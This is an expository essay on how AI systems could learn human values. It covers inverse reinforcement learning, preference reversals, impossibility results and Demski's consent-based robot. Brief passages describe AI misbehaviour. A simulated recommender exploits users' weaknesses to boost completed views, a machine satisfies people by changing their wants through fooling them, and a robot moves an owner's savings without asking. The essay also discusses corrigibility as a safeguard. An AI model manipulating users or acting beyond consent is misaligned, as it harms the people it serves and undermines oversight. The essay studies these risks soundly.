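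If annotators are judging answers by a standard, developers can aim at that standard directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role. For a general assistant, they start from what makes a human assistant good at the job. A good assistant does not claim to be certain about what someone wants. If a person is torn between two countries, the assistant helps her understand both without choosing for her. It gives her deeper values some priority over her immediate requests, and it refuses to harm other people for her.

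### Agreeing on the norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate and agree on these norms. Agreement serves here as a standard for norms, as it did for transactions on the view that agreement is what counts, but it need not be evidence of anyone's values. A cyclist and a taxi firm can agree on how much room self-driving cars should leave when they overtake, though the cyclist cares about safety and the firm about getting sued. An observer could learn from their agreement what the cars should do, but not what either side cares about.

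This is a sensible way to manage without a shared ranking of everything, because people can often accept the same rule for different reasons. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that negotiations may fail or cost too much, and suggest that developers could then use norms that people would hypothetically agree to. A developer who does this has to estimate what people care about and how they would fare without a deal, and then, like Posner's judge, attributes to them an agreement that he worked out himself.

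Real negotiations also favour people who are equipped to take part. Li warns that if AI systems depend on communities to articulate their own values, the results may be worse where there is little social infrastructure for doing so. Everyone can then formally agree to a norm that mostly reflects the values of those who had time to attend the meetings.

### An audit of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, checked how far AI researchers say what they mean by values. They started with four highly cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing and kept 94. Two annotators from the team read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

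They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% based values on principles. Most papers treated values as measurable (90%) and used some form of utility maximisation (87%), and 91% did not say whose values they meant.

How Smart and colleagues chose papers probably raised some of these figures. Their four starting papers helped to popularise training on human preferences, so papers that cite them are more likely than others to use preferences. The 79% figure is also less certain than it looks, because the annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Two people who each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would agree about 67% of the time.

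Using preferences does not always mean confusing them with values. In one of the four starting papers, which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values more broadly. A researcher who claims only this much can train a model on ratings without a theory of value. The audit counts against papers whose stated goal is alignment with human values but which measure only which of two answers people picked.

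### Preferences that depend on the question

Even a measurement of preferences may not find something that was already there. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between two imaginary bets in each of several pairs. One pair was:

- **Safe bet:** a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
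- **Long shot:** a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour later, the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. The results for six pairs were as follows.

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
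|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safe bet, they later asked a higher price for the long shot 83% of the time, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. The students had also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and these ratings were about as high when they later reversed as when they did not, so they were not simply indifferent between the bets.

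Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried to rule out carelessness. They tested 14 students one at a time, played the bets for real money, had the students make every choice and set every price three times, and reminded them of their earlier answers. The reversals became less common but still followed 56% of choices of the safe bet. One student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In a transcript of his interview, Lichtenstein asks whether he is satisfied with his bids and choices, and he says he is.

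One explanation is that the students did have a settled preference and the pricing question distorted it. In the first experiment, they asked an average of $3.56 more for the long shots than those bets were worth. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and not adjusting it down far enough. If so, an observer could discard the prices as mistakes and trust the choices.

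But their other results make it harder to treat the choices as the true preferences. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the amount a student could lose affected which bet he chose but not his prices, while the amount he could win affected his prices but not his choices. Choosing and pricing seem to have directed attention to different parts of the bet. A person who cares about both winning and losing has no obvious reason to treat either his choices or his prices as the true measure of what he wanted.

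### Building AI for changing preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, draw on this kind of research to argue that preferences are partly constructed through interaction, including the process of measuring them. They describe four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Although they count values as preferences, they agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a single fixed ranking cannot represent the four layers.

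In standard reinforcement learning, the reward function stays the same whatever the system does. Kanwal and Tran instead treat a person's preferences as part of the situation the system changes. At each step, the state of the world, her preferences and her beliefs depend on what they were before, what the system did, and how it presented her options. The system acts to improve her well-being within constraints on how it may change her.

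One constraint limits the total conflict, over time, between a person's layers of preference. Kanwal and Tran give the example of a man who works to support his family but works so much that family life suffers. An assistant that kept finding him extra shifts would serve his goal of earning more while undermining the commitment to his family behind that goal. Another constraint requires that he would endorse what happened, judged by his preferences at the end. Both require somebody to decide how much conflict or regret is acceptable, and the second is a weak safeguard if the system has shaped the preferences he ends up with.

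The evidence supports the conclusion that people sometimes have no preference until somebody asks, but not that they never do. Kanwal and Tran report that choosing an option most often changes how much people like it when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. The students had probably never thought about how to compare a 99% chance of $4 with a 33% chance of $16. But a woman who has spent three weekends looking at cars may well know which one she wants before the dealer asks.

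### Whether values are too vague to use

A developer who accepts all this still has to build something, and preferences are convenient because an annotator can record one with a click and a computer can add up thousands. An annotator can't record loyalty or dignity that way. If people disagree about what such words mean, a system told to respect these values may end up following its developer's interpretation of them.

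The audit gives this objection some support. Smart and colleagues asked whether each paper's idea of values was "thin", meaning purely calculating and instrumental, or "thick", meaning descriptive and set in a social context. The annotators agreed on the answer only 53% of the time, although they had helped to write the question.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that norms for a good assistant might once have seemed too vague to implement, but reply that developers already train models on people's judgments of whether answers are helpful, harmless and truthful. Language models have also learned from human writing to use many such words in the right contexts. A developer can therefore train a system to be more helpful without first defining helpfulness.

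Meaning Labs argues that reward functions are open to the charge of vagueness. Its critique of the assistance game describes a person who makes coffee while a robot watches. She may want to drink coffee, want her boss to have some, or only want to stay on her boss's good side. Each motive implies a different reward function, and the robot cannot tell which is right by watching her make coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar point about someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. One function that fits gives apples a higher number than oranges. Another gives a 1 to exactly that series of purchases, so it is useless for predicting what she will buy next. Her choices alone do not show which function is right, as with the last apple in the bowl.

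These replies show that developers can work with values they have not defined, and that reward functions are less precise than they look. But developers still need preferences as data. Annotators judge helpfulness by comparing answers, and their judgments can be unstable, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and treat preferences as evidence of values, not as something a system should aim to satisfy for its own sake.

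The view changes which question developers ask. An annotator may enjoy a flattering review of her essay more than a blunt one and still think the blunt one is more helpful. A developer who wants to satisfy her preferences could train on either what she enjoys or what she thinks is helpful, but one who wants to build a good assistant should train on what she thinks is helpful. He has to defend that choice on other grounds, because her answers don't show which of the two should count.

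## Whether values can be told apart from mistakes

A man spends 80 of 100 evenings on his phone and the other 20 reading novels. He prefers his phone if his choices directly reveal his preferences, but he may prefer reading if those choices must first be corrected for mistakes, such as giving in to temptation. To tell which is true, an observer has to know which evenings, if any, were mistakes. AI researchers have asked whether an observer could work that out from the man's behaviour alone, given unlimited data on it.

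### From behaviour to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine learns behaviour that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to give machines reward functions they could act on. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the method to revealed preference in economics.

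The inferred reward function has to match what a person wants when a machine is meant to act on her behalf, because a machine that only copies her will also copy her mistakes. For some other purposes, the two don't have to match. If a car learns from human drivers to brake smoothly, its passengers don't care what the drivers wanted.

To infer what a person wants from what she does, an observer needs a model of how her wants lead to her actions. Skalse and Abate say that most algorithms use one of three models. In the simplest, the person always takes the best available action. In the second, she usually takes it but sometimes errs at random. In the third, called maximal causal entropy, she balances gaining reward against keeping her behaviour random.

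### Eighty evenings out of a hundred

The second model is known as Boltzmann rationality, or noisy choice. For a single choice, its formula is:

probability of an option ∝ exp(β × its reward)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks what she values. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is large, she almost always picks the option she values most. For any β in between, she makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, which seems true of most people.

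The man is four times as likely to pick up his phone as a novel, so:

exp(β × (phone − reading)) = 80% ÷ 20% = 4

β × (phone − reading) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

His evenings fix only this product. Very different accounts of him fit equally well.

| β | Reward of phone minus reward of reading | What this says about him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | He prefers his phone |
| 2 | 0.69 | He prefers his phone by half as much, but chooses more reliably |
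| −1 | −1.39 | He prefers reading, and tends to pick what he values less |

The man has the same preference in the first two rows, and the difference between them is often harmless because the unit of reward is arbitrary. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that rescaling the reward can make no observable difference if the noise changes to match. The scale matters when β varies. Suppose the man also takes a walk instead of a bath on 80% of mornings. If he is twice as reliable in the morning as in the evening, he cares half as much about getting his walk as about getting his phone. A machine that assumed he was equally reliable all day would infer that he cared about both equally.

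The third row reverses the man's values. Watching him for another 10,000 evenings would make the 80% figure more precise but would not favour any row of the table. A β of −1 would be absurd if it applied to everything he did, since he would also tend to buy stale bread instead of fresh. But an observer who rejects it for that reason already knows that people like fresh bread, which the observer did not learn from the man's choices. A β that is negative only when a phone is within reach is not absurd, since plenty of people describe their evenings that way.

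Developers who train language models on people's ratings use the same kind of formula, and some let β vary between raters or types of feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting it depend on the particular response. Suppose raters compare a plain correct answer with a wrong one written in confident prose. Setting a low β only for raters who picked the wrong answer keeps the good judgments, whereas a low β for the whole comparison would discount everyone's. This refinement is sensible, but someone has to decide which choice shows the bias before the formula can correct for it.

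### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem goes far beyond the sign of β. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", the procedure, biases included, that turns the reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, and any reward function could have produced it given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless.

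This is less alarming than it sounds. Countless theories fit any set of data, and scientists cope by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not help here. They measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. For the man with the phone, the simplest pairs include these:

- He wants nothing, and follows a routine that happens to produce these evenings.
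- He is perfectly rational, and on each evening wants exactly what he does.
- He is perfectly perverse, and on each evening wants to avoid exactly what he does.

Each of these programs is a description of his behaviour plus a few extra lines. No other pair can be much shorter, because any pair that reproduces his behaviour must contain enough information to describe it.

Most people would find it more reasonable to say that he would like to read more, but his phone tempts him when he is tired. A program for this account has to specify how strong the temptation is, when it strikes and how much he enjoys novels. Armstrong and Mindermann think that any reasonable account will be longer than the three above, but they offer this as a conjecture because nobody has a precise definition of "reasonable". In support, they point out that biases vary in ways that are hard to summarise. In one study,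 irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

The reasonable account also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Adding two minus signs to a program in which he values reading and has certain weaknesses produces one in which he hates reading and has the reverse of those weaknesses. Both programs predict that he will spend his evenings the same way. This part of the argument does not depend on the conjecture.

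The proofs assume that the observer knows everything the person would do in every situation. This makes the result stronger, because watching the person in new situations would teach the observer nothing new. The proofs also assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right answer was one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not make the method work.

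A company that only wants to forecast how long the man will spend on his phone can use any of the pairs, because they all make the same forecast. The choice matters when a machine acts on the reward function. If the machine cannot rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, under at least one reward function the harm is at least half as bad as the worst it could have done.

### What the theorem leaves possible

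People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour, which the two call "normative assumptions". *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives some examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes.

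The modest assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the theory that they always choose what they value least. It also rules out theories that reverse both a person's values and how they pursue them. It doesn't rule out the theory that people are perfectly rational, since perfectly rational people would also do better than chance. That theory would be true if choices always revealed what people value. To rule it out, an observer has to claim that people sometimes fail to choose what they value, and specify how.

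Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. The chance that a user watches to the end depends equally on how well the video suits her preferences and how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, suit her weaknesses. When the system had information about both and aimed for completed views, users finished 77% of the videos but ended up about 2.4 points worse off than if they had done something else. When it picked the videos that best suited their preferences, users finished only 46% but ended up about 3 points better off. The points and the equal weighting are invented, so the results don't measure how much people lose on real video sites. But anyone who treated completed views as a record of these users' values would conclude that they wanted the cliffhangers.

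### Building the mistakes into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed the planner to make particular mistakes and then inferred a person's values, beliefs and weaknesses together. The mistakes came from false beliefs and from a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting. In its simplest version, a person divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*.

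| | $100 | $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing on the day | 100 ÷ 1 = 100 | 110 ÷ 2 = 55 |
| Choosing 30 days ahead | 100 ÷ 31 = 3.23 | 110 ÷ 32 = 3.44 |

A month ahead, she plans to wait for the $110. When the day comes, she takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues applied this to a woman looking for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Her walk fits neither preference. If she wanted doughnuts, the other branch was nearer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Under a model with only random errors, the walk is a fluke. Evans and colleagues can explain it as the walk of someone who prefers the café but did not foresee how tempting the doughnuts would be up close. A woman who did foresee it might take a longer route to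 avoid the shop. Her detour would be useful evidence because it is a choice about her own later choices, like setting a limit on phone use in advance.

In the paper's main test, someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long route to the café. A model without temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts. The paper's own model, which includes temptation, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% said she preferred the café.

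The two figures are close, but the 59% is a degree of confidence and the 54% is a share of people. The 54% also reflects a split of only 27 to 23, which could easily be chance. The experiment does suggest that roughly half the judges did not base their judgments on the number of visits.

Two other experiments show how much people's explanations of a choice depend on what they already know. Evans and colleagues told one group that the walker knew the town and showed them the walker's earlier trips to the café. This group gave its highest ratings to explanations that the walker was giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Another group saw much the same walks without this background and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested that the walker hadn't known a nearer shop was open, or liked the second doughnut shop better.

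Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out this method, because Evans and colleagues start with a short list of possible mistakes. But their model can find only the mistakes on that list, and they assume that impatience is a mistake by taking a person's undiscounted values as her preferences. An economist who thought that pleasure today matters more to the woman than pleasure later would draw a different conclusion from the same lunches.

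Evans and colleagues accept that researchers need a better standard than human judgment. Their judges may share a belief that doughnuts are a temptation and vegetarian food is not. Asking them whether they still see temptation when the woman sets off for doughnuts and ends up with a salad would help show whether they do.

### Decisions that could go either way

Some systematic mistakes do not hide what a person values. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies people who must choose between two actions without knowing which is correct. Its field, inverse decision theory, is about inferring how bad a person thinks each kind of error is.

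Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let *c* be the cost, by her values, of treating someone who is not having one, and 1 − *c* the cost of failing to treat someone who is. If a patient's chance of having a heart attack is *p*:

expected cost of treating = (1 − *p*) × *c*

expected cost of not treating = *p* × (1 − *c*)

The two are equal when *p* = *c*, so she should treat everyone whose chance is *c* or higher. If she treats patients whose chance is 10% or higher, *c* is 0.1, and she regards a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

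An observer can learn a doctor's threshold, *c*, only from doubtful cases. If every patient were plainly having a heart attack or plainly not, all doctors would treat the same people, and Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of such decisions would reveal *c*. Ellis and Huang similarly found that choices from easy pairs of lotteries revealed little about a subject. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, if patients' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 185 decisions are enough to locate *c* to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs ten times as many decisions.

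The observer can infer *c* even if the doctor makes systematic mistakes. Suppose she is rushed and looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, he can infer *c* about as easily as before. If he knows only that she is ignoring something, he can still infer it, but he generally needs to see more of her decisions and needs some further technical conditions to hold.

Laidlaw and Russell get this result by assuming that the doctor always prefers the correct decision to the wrong one. This rules out a doctor who wants her patients to die, a reversal of values that appealing to simplicity could not rule out. They also assume that the observer knows each patient's true chance and that the doctor draws the right conclusions from whatever evidence she uses.

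Without that last assumption, the ambiguity returns. Suppose a doctor treats patients whose true chance of a heart attack is at least 10%. She may estimate risks correctly and regard a missed heart attack as nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Or she may estimate every risk at twice its true size, so that she treats patients when she thinks their chance is at least 20%, and regard a missed heart attack as only four times as bad. Her treatment records would be the same in both cases. A hospital could tell which is true by asking her to write down her estimate of each patient's risk before she decides.

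### When the model is slightly wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how people choose, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 which errors are harmless. An observer who uses the noisy-choice model with the wrong β will still rank all courses of action correctly, as long as that β is positive. If the observer only needs to know which course is best, the model works as long as the person picks the best action more often than any other. But if the observer assumes that people never err, any departure from that model can lead to the wrong answer. And none of the three standard models can guarantee the right answer if the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to.

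The smoker who thought smoking was nearly harmless shows why the second kind of error matters. She values the pleasure of smoking at 5 and a certain illness at −100, and smoking raises her risk of that illness by 20 percentage points. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she values the pleasure at more than 20, mistaking her ignorance of the risk for a stronger liking for cigarettes.

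Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every course of action the same way. They proved that however small the error about the discount rate, there is no guarantee of a distance below 0.5. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error about discounting would lead to a similar answer.

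The proof relies on rewards and penalties that offset each other. Suppose a woman gives tomorrow 90% of the weight of today. A night out would bring her 90 points of pleasure and a hangover costing 100 points the next day:

90 − (90% × 100) = 0

She is indifferent. An observer who knows how much she enjoys the night, but thinks she gives tomorrow 91% of the weight, will infer that the hangover takes away 98.9 points, which is only 1.1 points too low. If the pleasure and the hangover were a thousand times larger, he would be out by about 1,100 points. A machine that used his figure for the hangover and her real discount rate would then calculate a gain of about 990 points from a night that is worth nothing to her overall, and that gain could outweigh everything else she cares about.

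Typical errors are probably much smaller than the worst case, because few people's lives contain pleasures and penalties that dwarf everything else and almost exactly cancel. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, though an observer would have to be sure the true one was not among them. They also point out that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. A real observer's estimate is therefore likely to be wrong by more than one percentage point.

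### Mistakes that do not fade

Some mistakes disappear as people gain experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning how to get what she wants. They prove that whether he can reliably infer her reward function depends on how her behaviour improves.

Other mistakes persist because they distort the experience a person learns from. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analysed an observer who sees someone's actions but not their results. Imagine a woman who tries the restaurants in her town and returns to those that seem good. She remembers 40% of her bad meals as good ones. A restaurant that is good half the time will therefore seem good to her 70% of the time:

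50% + (40% × 50%) = 70%

A woman with a biased view of restaurants will eat out exactly as an unbiased woman would in a town where every restaurant was as good as it seems to the first woman. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only where a woman eats can never tell which of the two she is. In their simulations, even the best possible method was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A simulated observer who also saw the true results could tell the two apart.

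Biechy and colleagues found a way to detect a different bias, in which the better a person expects things to be, the more she ignores bad experiences. The observer deliberately makes her experiences bad. If every meal at her favourite restaurant is suddenly terrible, an unbiased woman stops going, while a biased one carries on. In simulations, the observer could clearly tell the two apart after 16 rounds when he could make her keep returning, and after 27 when he had to wait for her to choose the restaurant. Biechy and colleagues say that this would be far too disruptive with real people, and that developers should be strictly forbidden to fabricate outcomes. They do not know what test would work for the woman who simply misremembers 40% of her bad meals.

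An observer could learn how good the food is by eating at the restaurant himself, which seems more direct than spoiling her dinners. He cannot learn this from her choices.

### Evidence other than choice

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which evidence about how someone decided can reveal her motive when her action cannot. A woman playing poker against Bob has a very strong hand, but he has been betting as if his is stronger. She calls, matching his bet instead of folding. Her call is consistent with two motives that give exactly opposite rewards. She may want to win his money, and have judged from her cards that she would probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and flattering his ego, and have judged from his confident manner that she would probably lose.

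If a card player told a friend during a hand that she expected to lose, the friend could infer that she was not after the money. Her statement helps a great deal, but the friend has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she expects. Using a brain scan instead would require knowing which activity represents her estimate of her chance of winning. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about reading a person's preferences from the workings of her brain.

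When the mistake is about a fact, the assumption can be modest. If the smoker stops once she learns the true risk, an observer can count her earlier purchases as mistakes by Bernheim's standard because she had misunderstood her options, and few people would object.

The man with the phone knows what an evening on it is like, so he has not misunderstood anything. Suppose he says each morning whether he regrets the previous evening, and he regrets 65 of the 80 evenings on his phone and none of the 20 with a novel. If regretted evenings count as mistakes, 15 evenings on the phone and 20 with a novel remain, so he prefers reading. If only misunderstandings count as mistakes, all 100 evenings remain, and he prefers the phone by 80 to 20. A system that learns from his evenings will apply one of these rules or a similar one, whether or not its developer has written it down. If the developer does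 write it down, the man can at least read it and object.

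## Whether asking for consent removes the need to infer values

An assistant could ask the man whether he wants his phone locked at nine, lock it if he says yes, and otherwise leave it alone. He would get the help he asked for without the assistant having to decide which of his 80 evenings on the phone were mistakes, so the assistant would seem not to need a theory of his values.

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, sketched an alternative to value learning in *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He proposed a machine that acts only with informed consent. He took the idea from libertarian thought and calls it very rough, but he thinks it is in some ways closer to what people do when they try to help.

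### Two golems

Demski starts with a golem, a clay creature from Jewish folklore, that suffers terribly at every moment but says it wants to go on living. Someone who cares only about its welfare, meaning its pleasure and pain, would kill it, while someone who cares about its preferences would let it live. Demski's friend Andrew Forrester also wanted to let it live, but because its life was nobody else's business. He would allow people to offer the golem an easy means of suicide, as long as the choice remained its own.

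Demski changed the case to separate preference from autonomy, a person's say over her own life. The new golem hates every moment and would prefer to die, but cannot admit this to itself. It believes it loves life and would need a very long time to discover otherwise. Killing it would now satisfy its preference, but respect for its autonomy still rules that out. Demski would talk with the golem about what it wants without trying to convince it that it wants to die. Philosophers also cite autonomy more often than any other value to explain why consent has the power it has, according to Healey (2022) in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*.

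Both golems suffer, and both say that they want to live. A machine that acted on preferences would have to work out which one it had met, and might kill a golem that truly wanted to live. If it acted only on consent, it could leave both alone without knowing which was which, since neither has agreed to die. Consent therefore removes the need to infer values when nobody has said yes and doing nothing is an option. A household robot, however, has to act to be useful.

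### A robot that waits for permission

Demski imagines a woman who buys a robot that follows this rule. The robot needs no further permission to sit in her house, because she put it there, but it does need her consent to watch her. It presumes that she has agreed, because the box carried prominent warnings, and it has to watch her to work out what else she agrees to. If it concludes that she does not understand that it is watching, it may switch itself off.

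The robot does nothing else until it is confident that she has read the whole manual. She can then give it orders, but she should first consent to discussing what they mean. If she doesn't, the robot will often fail to carry out an order and will not explain why, because she has not permitted it to ask questions or warn her of consequences she may have missed.

She can also invite it to discuss how they could work together. It may then ask what she likes and where she struggles, and suggest ways to help. It will not choose its questions to learn as much as possible about her, because many people find some subjects uncomfortable and her invitation did not cover prying. It also has to be careful about what it infers from things she lets slip. She might not expect or want even to be asked whether she minds discussing her health.

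Demski is unsure whether the robot may encourage its customer to talk more openly, and suggests that a warning in the manual could lead her to expect this and so consent to it. One commenter was reminded of websites that treat further browsing as consent to cookies, and of user agreements that nobody reads. Demski's robot has to meet a higher standard than those websites, because it must be confident that she read and understood the warning. But its manufacturer decides how much confidence is enough, and a more cautious setting makes the robot slower to act for her.

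### What its owner has to understand

In the comments, Demski defines informed consent roughly as a person wanting something and understanding the consequences of the AI doing it. The "something" is a range of plans the AI might follow, with a probability for each. A woman who sends the robot out for bananas agrees that it may take either of two streets and buy green bananas if the shop has no yellow ones, but not that it may take bananas from a neighbour's kitchen.

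Nobody understands every consequence of an errand. Demski points out that a small action can eventually change which hurricanes hit which cities, and that a robot's owner can give informed consent to its buying bananas without knowing this. But if the robot chose its steps so that the hurricanes would cause an economic collapse, it would need separate consent for that. Demski says telling these cases apart is difficult in the same way as designing an impact measure, a formula for how much an AI's actions change the world. Such a formula should ignore changes to the weather when the robot is just buying bananas, but count them when it chose its steps to cause the collapse.

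More ordinary consequences also cause trouble. Suppose the robot foresees that it will have to cross a picket line to reach the shop. Many owners would not care, but to a union organiser this may be the only fact about the errand that matters. The robot cannot tell its owner every detail it foresees, so it must already have some idea of what she values to decide which ones to mention.

### Explicit and inferred consent

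Demski considers making the robot ask before everything it does, and finds this so impractical that it is almost meaningless. If the robot knows that its owner takes cream in her coffee, it should add the cream without asking. Under a strict rule, she would have to approve each movement of its arm. The rule would also give verbal consent a special status, although people can sometimes agree with a glance. An explicit yes can also mislead, because a person may say it under duress.

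Demski accepts that explicit consent makes misunderstandings much less likely. A commenter suggested that a robot could repeat orders in its own words. For example, if a woman asked for coffee in bed, the robot could check whether she wanted the coffee poured into the bed.

Demski would rather have the robot demand more confidence when more is at stake. Suppose each question annoys its owner by 1 unit, and unwanted cream would annoy her by 20. (These figures are invented.) The robot should add the cream without asking if:

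chance that she objects × 20 < 1

The robot therefore has to be more than 95% sure that she would agree. If a wrong bank transfer would do her 10,000 units of harm, it has to be more than 99.99% sure. Her past habits will hardly ever justify that much confidence, so in practice the robot will ask about her money but not about her coffee.

But the 20 and the 10,000 are estimates of how much she would mind, so they are estimates of her values. Demski notes that measuring importance creates its own safety concerns. A robot that underestimated how much she cared about her savings might move them without asking.

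Demski concedes that his approach seems to face "essentially all the same conceptual difficulties as value learning, if not more". The robot has to infer a person's beliefs to determine whether she is informed, and her desires to determine whether she consents. Saying yes is also behaviour, and it can be explained in several ways, just as a man spending his evenings on his phone can.

Part of the difficulty comes from including wanting in the definition of consent. The man who lent his car to a friend consented without caring whether the friend used it. A robot that needed only permission would have less to infer, because it could skip the question of what its owner wanted, though it would still have to check for duress and misunderstanding. But it would also carry out her orders when it had good reason to think she would hate the results.

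Even on Demski's definition, the robot has less to infer than a value learner does. It needs to know whether its owner wants this errand done, not how she ranks it against everything else the robot might do. It can use a poor guess about her values to decide what to offer, because if the guess is wrong, she can refuse and lose only a moment.

Sometimes a machine cannot usefully ask anyone for consent. People take animals to the vet and change babies' nappies without their consent, and Demski suggests that other principles may apply to those who cannot give informed consent. These might also apply to adults when a machine's actions have consequences that no human could understand. He also sees no way to get consent from all of humanity. A machine could ask only the people its action affects, but an action that affected the whole future would seem to need everyone's agreement, so any one person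 could block it.

### Autonomy as a safeguard

One reader thought a good value learner would not need Demski's rule, because people value autonomy and a machine that learned their values would respect it. The reader also asked why anyone should impose autonomy on people who do not value it.

Demski replied that the same argument would make corrigibility unnecessary. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off, and a perfect value learner would do this anyway if people truly wanted it to. Building in corrigibility still makes sense in case the value learning goes wrong, and Demski thinks respect for autonomy would be similarly useful. A machine allowed to do only what people understand is less likely to grant a wish in a way that horrifies them. It is also less likely to satisfy people by changing what they want, which he says usually involves fooling them.

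The reader saw a difference between autonomy and corrigibility, because people probably want autonomy for its own sake but want corrigible machines only for what the machines help them achieve. The reader accepted that a developer could still build in respect for autonomy purely as a safeguard. But the reader thought the proposal seemed to share several problems with other attempts to make AI safe without giving it a goal, which Shah's *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) discusses. One problem is that these machines leave decisions to people, who may decide badly if a machine changes their surroundings faster than they can follow.

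Checking for consent adds little protection if the check fails whenever the machine misjudges what a person wants. Suppose a machine misjudges what she wants in 10% of cases and whether she has consented in 10% of cases. If the errors are unrelated, both happen in only 1% of cases. If they come from the same false belief about her, both could happen in as many as 10%. A machine that infers consent from her habits runs this risk, because it uses the same habits to infer what she wants. An explicit yes gives it new evidence. Developers who want consent as a safeguard therefore have a reason to make their machines ask aloud more often than Demski's coffee example suggests.

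Another reader thought that informed consent would be easier to learn than values because it is less complex. A machine that learns values slightly wrong can behave very badly, but one that learned informed consent reasonably well would probably behave well, though not as well as possible. The reader also saw a disadvantage compared with corrigibility. A somewhat corrigible machine would have a reason to become more corrigible, because its users would prefer that, but a machine that merely obeys a limit has no similar reason to improve the limit.

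Informed consent has the shorter definition, but something can be quick to describe and still hard to find, like next week's winning lottery numbers. To apply Demski's definition, a machine has to work out what a person wants and understands, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence of how hard that is.

### When one side can predict the answer

Even a machine that always recognised informed consent would face a problem that *Consent across power differentials* (Kumar, 2024) illustrates with a babysitter. The babysitter knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and say in each situation he might set up. For example, she might refuse a bath before her story but accept one after it. He wants to respect her wishes, but by choosing how to ask, he in effect chooses her answer.

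Kumar argues that a party with enough power can manipulate any sign of consent it relies on, even by accident. That power may come from force or money, or from being faster, better informed or better at predicting people. He mentions advertising and colonisation as cases where the powerful side mostly has its own agenda. He then sets selfish motives aside and asks what someone who wants to respect another person should do.

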